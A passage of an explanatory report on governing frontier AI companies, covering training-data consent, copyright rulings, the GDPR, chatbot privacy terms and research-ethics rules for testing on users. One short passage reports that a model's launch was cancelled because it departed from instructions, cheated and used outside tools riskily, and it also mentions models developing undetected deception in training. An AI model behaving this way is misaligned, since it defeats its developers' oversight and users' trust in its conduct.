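# Governing the companies that build frontier language models: consent, disclosure, liability and oversight

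## The companies, their models and the ways to hold them to account

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write prose or code, answer questions and operate other software. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models. Laws usually define the term as a company whose training runs exceed a set amount of computing power. Governance of these companies covers the rules and institutions that let outsiders, including users, courts, regulators and people who don't use the models, influence what the companies do and hold them accountable for it.

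### Who the companies are and how they earn money

A frontier model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, so few companies make one. Ball and Ramakrishnan, a policy analyst and a law professor, put the number of American firms at five to ten in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini and Meta makes Meta AI. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts*.

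ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta claimed more than a billion for Meta AI in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that these figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI counts weekly users and its rivals count monthly users.

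Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, and it also sells subscriptions. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in $10 billion and lost $10.9 billion, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The gap in revenue is somewhat smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Google depends far less on selling its models. Search brought in about half of its parent company Alphabet's $127.58 billion in revenue that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue,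 falling net income* (2026).

Some of these customers have far more leverage than others. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over a year, and the five largest supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Customers that large can negotiate terms and threaten to leave. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The others can stop using it, which costs OpenAI some advertising income, but none has a contract large enough to bargain over.

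### Six stages, and who can be harmed at each

A model passes through six stages: collecting data, training, internal testing and use, release, use by the public, and actions by agents.

**Collecting data.** Companies gather text, images and code from the web, from licensed archives and in some cases from users' own conversations. This can harm authors whose work is copied to build a product that competes with them, and people whose personal details appear in the scraped pages. In *Comparative perspectives on the regulation of large language models*, an editorial introducing a set of legal papers, Poncibò and Ebers (2025) report Hannah Ruschemeier's point that a company can hardly guarantee to erase one person's data from such a collection. They also report Jerome De Cooman's argument that if buyers cannot tell human work from machine work, they will pay less for both. On that argument, even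 authors whose books no company copied can lose income.

**Training.** The developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The risk at this stage falls on the public. Someone may steal the model or the methods behind it, or the model may develop a tendency to deceive that its makers don't notice. Anthropic disclosed in a document for investors that it had delayed training one powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

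**Internal testing and use.** Staff test the model for faults and use it inside the company, sometimes long before the public hears of it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. If he is right, much of the most consequential use will happen inside the company. At this stage a model can harm employees, and also outsiders if it reaches their computers during testing. In September 2026 OpenAI itself decided to call off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before its annual conference. The model too often departed from its instructions, tended to cheat and sometimes used outside tools even when that was risky, TVN24 reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

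**Release.** A company can offer a model through an app, through a programming interface that other firms build on, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall weights after people have copied them. A company that spends two more months on testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Low prices can also hurt competitors. OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win market share while, on Jin's figures, its costs ran at about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. A smaller firm without OpenAI's investors could not do the same for long.

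Once the public can use a model, it can give users false or dangerous advice. People who never use the model can also be hurt, for instance when a bank uses it to turn down their loan or a swindler uses it to write convincing letters.

**Actions by agents.** An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI's agents, called dots, act without a prompt and have their own remote computers. With the user's permission, they sign in to websites and make purchases, though Mediasat reports that the user must confirm every payment. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that dots connect to more than 10,000 services and that users can watch tasks in progress and stop them. An agent may still send a mistaken email or make a wrong restaurant booking before its user checks. The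 colleague or restaurant that receives it never agreed to deal with an agent.

### What accountability consists of

Accountability is a relationship in which a company must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A description of that relationship must specify which company answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a public offering of shares. Of its 335 pages, 94 set out risk factors, including that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. People who buy the shares can sue if the document misstates something important. Securities law gives no claim to people injured in such a catastrophe unless they also own shares, so whether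 Anthropic is accountable to them for the harm depends on other law.

Four means of holding a company to account recur throughout this subject:

- Informed consent is agreement given freely by a person who understands what is proposed and may refuse. It acts before harm.
- A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell the public or a regulator specified facts. It acts before harm when it covers a safety plan, and after harm when it covers an incident.
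- Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm. It acts afterwards, although the prospect of paying can make a company more careful beforehand.
- Oversight means that an outsider checks the company's work and, in its strongest form, can order the company to stop. It can act before release and for as long as the model runs.

These ways of holding companies to account depend on one another. Someone who sues a developer needs to know how it tested the model, and often only a disclosure requirement or an outside audit will have revealed this.

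### Three things a law can target: the model, the use or the company

A legislature writing a law for frontier AI has to decide what makes someone subject to it. The law can impose duties based on a model's properties, the use of AI for purposes such as hiring, or the kind of company involved.

Laws that target models mostly rely on a compute threshold. Their duties apply when the number of multiplications and additions used in training exceeds a set figure, which a developer can estimate before training starts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and 10²⁶, ten times higher, in California and New York. The method is attractive because a regulator can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do, and because it requires no paperwork from ordinary users of AI.

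The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is only a rough proxy. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no finding in machine learning ties it to catastrophic risk. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans and reasonable care from developers of models above that threshold. An amendment limited the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million in computing, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed count of operations would in time have covered ordinary models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

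That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, and it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this kind do better when they have more computing power to answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which according to TVN24 had nearly the same abilities as GPT-6.1 Astra at a fifth of the price. Price is a loose guide to training compute, so the case is only suggestive.

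Computing power is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training text for another, or restart a failed run from a midpoint, and legislators have to decide whether that computing power counts. Two states could decide differently for the same model. A legislature could avoid this problem by defining the covered models by their dangerous capabilities instead, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

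The argument for regulating the uses of models is that this is where people get hurt. The same model may draft a birthday message and help to reject a mortgage application, and only the second use needs much scrutiny. Regulating uses leaves developers free to experiment, and a rule about mortgages binds every lender, whichever company trained the model. Part of the EU's AI Act takes this approach, setting strict requirements for AI in sensitive areas such as healthcare and law enforcement.

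HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies other than small businesses to produce risk management plans and impact assessments if they used AI in decisions affecting people's access to jobs, credit, insurance and the like. Two critics read its definition of a decision as so broad that an employer might have owed an assessment for advertising a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A tighter definition would fix much of that problem. Redrafting would do less to answer their other objection, which is that a tendency to deceive develops in training and the user, who may be the one deceived, can neither detect nor repair it.

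Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore attach the duties to the company. Their sample wording covers any entity that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug maker. A drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so regulators deal with drugs one at a time. But a failure inside a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so many of the rules for banks depend on what sort of institution the bank is.

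Several dangers don't come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or the management might quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Other dangers come from combinations of systems. A highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons may be tolerable by itself, and so may a weak model that does know something about them, but the two may be dangerous together if one company has both. Rules for the company also suit training and internal use, when there are no customers yet and perhaps nothing that counts as a new model. A developer could report regularly on what it has found in all its systems.

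Companies might try to stay under the $1 billion threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the split would be obvious. Dangerous capabilities may also become cheap enough that a company spending well below $1 billion could build a model that helps someone make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

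Their expectation that a spending threshold would need less updating than a compute threshold may also be wrong. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs reached $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Some of that money goes on serving customers, but the increase suggests that a spending threshold can go out of date quickly too.

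Legislatures often measure a company's size by revenue, usually in addition to a compute threshold. Revenue is easy to verify, and a revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups. But revenue is a weak sign of danger, because a laboratory can run on investors' money for years before it sells much. Anthropic was already at the frontier in 2024, when its revenue was $386 million, so a $500 million threshold would have left it out.

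A law can also combine these methods by using a compute threshold to pick out the companies and then imposing duties on each company's conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this could be a sensible intermediate step, and the frontier laws of California and New York broadly follow this pattern.

### The general law that still applies

General law applies to frontier AI. People who call it "unregulated" usually mean that no statute deals with it by name and no agency has to approve a model. Contract law governs the terms that users accept and the agreements that business customers negotiate. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets an injured person sue over carelessness or a defective product, with or without a contract. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that SB 1047 may partly have spelled out a duty of reasonable care that developers already owed. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive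 practices, so the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, or a state attorney general can bring a case over a false claim about a chatbot's safety. Privacy law, notably the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, limits what companies may do with personal data, and copyright law limits the copying of authors' work. Identity fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used AI. Most of this law, however, is enforced after the harm has occurred. It generally requires an injured person or a public official to bring a case and prove who caused the harm, which is difficult when the harm is spread over millions of people or when the company holds the evidence.

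## Consent to the use of people's writing, personal data and conversations

Consent can first matter when a company collects text to train a model. Whether the company must ask anyone depends on the kind of text. Copyright law covers published works, and privacy law covers information about people, no matter who wrote it. Conversations with a chatbot fall mostly under the developer's own terms, along with any privacy law that applies where the user lives.

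### Published works

To train a model, a developer downloads books and articles, stores them and copies them again while preparing them for the model. In the United States the developer needs the copyright owner's permission unless the copying is fair use, a defense that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. If the copying is fair use, an author's refusal has no legal effect. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. They often concentrate on the purpose and the market, according to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026). A use that does something new with the work is "transformative" and more likely to be fair.

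The first ruling on training a large language model came in June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic. *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025) reports that an Anthropic cofounder downloaded 196,640 pirated books in early 2021 and at least five million more copies that June. The company took another two million from a second pirate library in 2022. It also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not.

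Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library, with possible damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and settled for $1.5 billion, less than a tenth of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A federal judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them by the time of approval (AP, 2026). Some 350 authors opted out, several of them hoping to win more in their own suits (Los Angeles Times, *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors*, 2026). Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but the settlement does not bind other courts (Thubron, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*). The money compensates authors for piracy. On Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book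 and trained on it without asking anyone's permission.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on narrower grounds in Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by 13 authors. He found fair use on the evidence before him but warned that a developer whose model floods the market for human-written books could lose in a better-prepared case, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). The plaintiffs have since asked for permission to appeal.

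On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a license, so ROSS trained on memos that a third party had prepared from thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. The court found this "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw and could have trained on the judges' opinions, which are free. In a footnote, the court distinguished generative AI from the ROSS tool, which could only return existing passages.

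The court also counted the loss of a possible market for licensing headnotes as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says this is hard to reconcile with the two California rulings. Alsup held that copyright law does not entitle authors to such a market, and Chhabria called the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer needed a license, which is the question the court is trying to decide. Baker Botts suggests that the dispute over fees may matter only if a judge has already found that the training was not transformative. In September the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers against OpenAI and Microsoft without reaching the issue. It ruled that the programmers had not made clear that they were suing over training inputs, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI,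 Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the owner opts out by reserving that right. A publisher can do this in a form that software can read, and a developer that still copies the work for training cannot rely on this exception to copyright.

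The scope of the exception is disputed. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, a society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular songs and that users were responsible for the output. The court held that lyrics memorized in a model's weights are a copy, that the exception covers copying for analysis but not this kind of retention, and that OpenAI was responsible for the output. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal.

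Like Company v. Google, brought by a Hungarian publisher, is the first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He thought the questions about training were hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that Szpunar nonetheless thought the text and data mining exception generally covers training, if the developer has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not reserved its rights. A chatbot's answers, however, may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets around a paywall or reuses an article's wording so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. The opinion does not bind the court, which will rule in the coming months.

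The European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026) welcomed Szpunar's support for reservations written in ordinary language, but objected that publishers cannot enforce a right if they cannot find out whether a developer used their work. Like Company's claim about training faced this difficulty.

### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to process personal data only on one of several legal grounds set out in the law. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires a company to have a genuine interest, to need the data for it, and to check that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. A developer that relies on consent can use data only from people who have agreed, while one that relies on legitimate interests may use data from anyone who has not objected, including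 people who have never heard of the company.

KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from Germany, notes that developers often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for training, though lawyers dispute whether they may. A right to object is of little use to people who do not know their data is being processed. In May 2024 the social network X began passing European users' posts to xAI to train Grok, according to a complaint by the privacy group noyb. Most users learned of it from another user's widely read post in late July. Silicon UK's *Privacy Group Files GDPR Complaints Over X AI Data Plans* reports that an Irish court heard X had offered a way to object only several weeks after the processing started, and that X agreed to suspend the processing for a time.

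The EU may soon settle the dispute in the developers' favor. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would state in the GDPR that companies may train AI on personal data on the ground of legitimate interests. The member states opposed that article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October 21, however, they had adopted a version of it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission must then agree on a text, so the existing rules still applied in December 2026.

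Max Schrems, who leads noyb, calls the change a "digital expropriation". The GDPR now allows processing for particular purposes, such as preventing fraud, and noyb objects that the new article would favor a technology whatever its purpose. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the argument that advertising that is unlawful without consent today might become lawful if a company used AI to do it. The draft wording in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) is milder than this suggests. It still refers to the GDPR's ordinary rule on legitimate interests, which includes weighing people's rights, and the Council kept the right to object. A regulator could still stop a particular company, but it would find it much harder to argue that training on personal data generally needs consent.

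The United States has no general federal privacy law. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19 other states have passed privacy laws since California passed its consumer privacy act. California's law is the broadest, but it excludes most publicly available information, such as public social media profiles. Americans whose old posts end up in a training set usually have no right to be asked or to object.

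### Conversations with chatbots

People tell chatbots things they would not post publicly. King and colleagues examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reserve the right to do with those conversations. They collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, following its links, and opening new accounts to see the notices shown to users. They sorted the provisions by hand into categories, mostly from California's privacy law, and checked one another's work.

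All six companies appeared to train on users' conversations by default. The evidence for Amazon is limited, because its written policies don't mention AI training and the researchers had to rely on a notice in the chatbot. Anthropic used to train only on the conversations of users who had opted in, but in September 2025 it began including everyone who does not opt out. OpenAI and Microsoft also offered an opt-out, but Meta offered no clear one. The paper is inconsistent about Google, because its table lists an opt-out but its text describes no clear way to use one.

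Opting out can also shorten how long a company stores conversations. Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days if the user opts out and for five years otherwise. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some conversations indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Microsoft also excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. The other companies that allowed teenage users did not say that they treated them differently.

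Developers typically leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer chooses to share it, while ordinary users have to find a setting to opt out. OpenAI labels that setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticize as an appeal to guilt. Most people never change a default, so the company's choice of default largely decides whose conversations it gets. The study is limited because a privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do, not what it does. Nobody outside the companies knows how much chat text goes into a training run.

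American law adds little protection here. The federal medical privacy law does not cover general-purpose chatbots, even when a user describes an illness in detail, as King (2025) told a House subcommittee.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Respondents rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than email or social media posts, and 82% considered them sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. People may share such information even if they care about privacy, since someone with a worrying symptom may want an answer badly enough to accept a risk they dislike. On average, respondents refused to give access to their email or search history in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month.

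The survey also tested what would make sharing acceptable. Each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which the researchers varied who received the conversations, where and for what purpose, and whether the user had agreed. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing identifying details improved the ratings. Neither the purpose nor whether a hospital or a technology company received the data made a detectable difference. The survey had 300 respondents, all ChatGPT users, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The result still counts against the idea that a good enough purpose can replace consent.

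A user's consent does not cover the other people they write about. Someone who asks for advice about a sister's depression gives the company information about her, and no setting lets the sister refuse.

### Why data is hard to withdraw from a trained model

A person can change their mind after agreeing, or learn only later that a company used their data. Even if the company deletes every copy in its data sets, the data still influences any model already trained on it, because each passage slightly shifted a very large number of weights and no particular weight holds it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model need not keep a person's data as a separate record that someone could look up, correct or erase. Even so, models sometimes memorize text word for word, especially when it is rare or appears many times in the data. Researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI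 model, to reproduce people's names and contact details.

A developer asked to delete personal data from a trained model can respond in several ways. It can retrain the model without the data, at great expense. It can try "unlearning", further training meant to remove particular information, though nobody has a reliable way to confirm that the information is gone. It can also train the model not to repeat the data, or filter its output, but the data still influences the model. European regulators have not required any one of these methods. The European Data Protection Board, their joint body, treats the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from a model as central to whether the model counts as anonymous, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to anonymous data.

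Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. The Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete algorithms along with the personal data behind them, but King and colleagues found no such case against a large language model developer. It is hard to imagine an agency doing this to a product with a billion users because of some of its training data. The Anthropic settlement requires the company to destroy the pirated files but leaves Claude in use. In practice, withdrawing consent can keep data out of the next model, provided the developer also removes it from the data sets it reuses.

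### California's training-data law

Authors and internet users can refuse the use of their work only if they know that a company has it or wants it. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in the state to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover the sources and owners of the data sets, their approximate size, the period of collection, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. It does not have to list individual works, so an illustrator might learn that a data set covers a site where she posts her drawings, but not whether it includes any of them (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). AB 2013 has no enforcement provision, so the state attorney general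 would have to use California's unfair competition law.

xAI sued to block the law. It argued that its choice of data sets is a trade secret, so that forced publication would take its property without compensation, and that the law violates its freedom of speech. On March 5, 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that data sets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had offered generalizations about the industry and little about its own data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which weakens the claim that compliance gives away valuable secrets. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later.

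In the trial court xAI also argued that consumers don't care about training data. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, reply that AB 2013 is like an ingredient label, and that images of child sexual abuse were discovered in a widely used data set only because outsiders could inspect it. That example supports a stronger requirement than AB 2013's, though, because researchers found the images by looking at the data itself, and a summary written by the developer would probably not have mentioned them.

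Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, make a broader criticism of such laws. They describe three fallacies, each a gap between what a disclosure rule promises and what it delivers:

- The specification gap lies between a law's goal and the facts it makes companies disclose. Someone who wants to know whether a company trained on their novel needs to be able to look up that novel, and a general description of the data cannot tell them.
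- The enforcement gap lies between the duty on paper and any check that the disclosure is true. Nobody can tell by questioning a chatbot whether its developer obtained consent, so a false statement may come to light only if a worker or supplier complains.
- The impact gap lies between publication and any change in what developers do or the public understands. Most people don't read disclosures, and a company can comply without altering its data collection.

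These criticisms are strongest where the goal is individual consent. A summary can still help a journalist or lawyer decide where to look, and in a lawsuit a judge can order the company to hand over much more. A rule requiring a search tool that shows whether a given work is in the training data would serve authors better. Shen and colleagues discuss that kind of access but note that it becomes unreliable for short or widely copied passages. The EU also requires a public summary of training data, under rules that a later section covers.

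### Asking first, allowing refusal, or paying

The main objection to requiring consent is that it cannot work at this scale. A training set may draw on billions of pages. Many have no identifiable author, and any one page adds so little to the model that finding its author would cost more than any fee worth paying. Even when a company can ask for consent, people tend to click "agree" without reading the terms.

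The objection that asking people is impractical is weak for conversations, because the company already has an account and a screen through which to ask. Anthropic asked its users to opt in until September 2025. An opt-in rule would leave developers with less data, from a less varied group of people, and Microsoft argues that varied conversations help its models with regional languages and cultural references. That is a reason to persuade users, and perhaps to offer them something, but it doesn't make asking them impractical. If only one company asked, it would give up data that its rivals kept, so a rule would have to bind all of them. King and colleagues recommend that legislators require opt-in.

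The Anthropic settlement shows that finding the owners of commercially published books is feasible. Within a year of the deal, rights holders had claimed about 91% of the 482,000 books. They had an incentive of $3,000 per book, and the lawyers had a list of titles to work from, so this doesn't show that a developer could find the people who wrote ordinary web pages.

Collective licensing could extend this to more works. A society such as GEMA grants one license for its members' catalog, collects the fee and divides it among them, so the developer negotiates once. Its members usually give up the right to refuse a particular developer, and the society has to decide how to share the money when nobody can measure what each song contributed to a model. Legislators could go further and impose a compulsory fee, which would pay authors without giving them any right to refuse.

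Private licensing deals are already common, but the seller is often a platform rather than the people who wrote the text. Google, for example, has reportedly licensed users' posts from Reddit. Private licensing also favors the richest developers, who can outbid universities and start-ups.

An opt-out is the easiest option for developers, and it suits professional publishers that have lawyers and control their own websites. It works badly for individuals, who would have to learn of each developer's plans and refuse each one separately. It also doesn't cover copies that other people have posted. For this reason, King and colleagues recommend that developers remove sensitive personal information from chats by default, whatever the user has agreed to. The same approach makes sense for scraped pages, because the people they describe often had no part in publishing them and developers are unlikely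 to ask for their consent.

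## Consent to being tested on and to bearing the risks

Developers also learn from users by testing changes on them. When OpenAI thinks a new version of a model may be an improvement, it gives that version to a small number of users and studies their ratings, preferences and usage, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This is an A/B test, which compares how different people respond to different versions of a product. A university researcher who wanted to run a similar test for a scientific paper would usually have to submit the plan to an ethics committee first.

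### The American rules for research on people

For four decades the US Public Health Service studied the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, and kept effective treatment from them so as not to interrupt the project. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a commission to work out ethical principles for research. Its 1979 report, *The Belmont Report*, sets out three:

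- Respect for persons. People should decide for themselves what happens to them, and those who cannot decide need protection. In research this usually requires informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness.
- Beneficence. Researchers should avoid doing harm, and should make the benefits of a study as large and the risks as small as they can.
- Justice. The burdens of research should not fall on people merely because they are easy to find or to pressure, while others enjoy the results.

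The commission also separated research from practice. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment to help one patient is practicing medicine. Research aims at generalizable knowledge, meaning conclusions that hold beyond the people in the study. The commission thought an activity with any element of research should undergo review.

Federal agencies put these principles into a shared set of regulations called the Common Rule. Researchers must get their plans approved by an institutional review board, a committee usually based at their own university or hospital, before they start. According to Michelle Meyer's *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers* (2018), the board reads the consent form, weighs the risks to participants against the expected benefits and looks at how the researchers choose participants. A board can also waive consent under certain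 conditions.

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for anyone who tests a drug, medical device or other product it regulates on people, even if the testing is privately funded. Marshall University tells its researchers that the FDA's definition of research covers any experiment with such a product and human subjects, even if the experiment isn't meant to produce general knowledge. Most universities go further than the law requires and send all their research on people to a review board.

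### Why a company's tests usually fall outside the rules

If a developer gave half a million users a chattier version of its model for two weeks to see whether they used it more, the Common Rule would probably not apply.

The simplest is that the developer is a private company paying for its own test. Even if it also does research for a federal agency, its agreement with the government covers only the funded study.

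Whether the Common Rule covers a test also depends on the test's purpose. A company that only wants to improve its own product is not trying to contribute to generalizable knowledge, even if it runs the same experiment a scientist would. In 2012 Facebook changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that nearly 700,000 users saw, to find out whether moods spread. The public heard of the experiment because Facebook published the result in a scientific journal in 2014. Meyer points out that if Facebook had described the same experiment as quality improvement, or never published it, the Common Rule would not have applied even to a federally funded company. She worries that imposing the rule on companies would lead them to publish less.

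Of the conditions for being covered by the Common Rule, a company comes closest to meeting the one that its users be "human subjects". The rule counts a researcher's deliberate change to a person's surroundings as an intervention, and a new chatbot personality might qualify. But the current rule exempts some harmless behavioral studies if the participants agree in advance. When Meyer wrote, regulators had not settled whether clicking "accept" on a website's general terms would count as agreeing.

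State law can reach further, as in Maryland, which requires anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal regulations, whoever pays for it. MediaPost reported that in 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry told the state's attorney general that Facebook had broken this law, as had the dating site OkCupid, which had lied to users about how compatible they were with possible dates. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) objected that this reading would make ordinary product changes legally risky in many industries. The objection is a little overstated, because a state that borrows the federal rules presumably borrows their definition of research too, and a company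 that keeps its results to itself can still say it was only improving a product.

Presidents and advisory bodies have proposed extending the Common Rule to all research on people. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, opponents prevailed by arguing that this would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce when most of the extra studies carry little risk. Meyer reports that a user of Microsoft's Bing was in about 15 experiments on any given day, and few people would want to fill out a consent form for each. The argument has some merit for tests like these, but it is weaker for a test that changes how a chatbot responds to someone in despair.

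AI researchers are also less strict about ethics review and consent than researchers in medicine or psychology. For *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind used a language model to check papers from two big AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Among the papers that collected data from human participants, about 26% reported an independent ethics review and 18% reported consent. Some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it, so the true figures could be higher.

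### What users accept instead

Users of a chatbot agree to a contract. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms that a consumer in the EU would have found in November 2025 for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat. Two people read each company's terms with the same list of questions. None of the six companies clearly described the features of its service or promised any level of quality or accuracy. All six reserved the right to change the service without notice, although they gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms.

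OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for users outside Europe require them to accept ChatGPT "as is" and use its output at their "sole risk". OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Disputes go to private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and users give up the right to join a class action. These limits apply only as far as the law allows, which a later section examines.

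A user who clicks "accept" agrees to a legal relationship with the company, but this falls far short of consent to an experiment by the Belmont commission's three elements. The terms describe no particular test or its risks, and few people read them. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but under the terms they can avoid trying new versions of the model only by leaving.

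### Koko and the Zurich experiment

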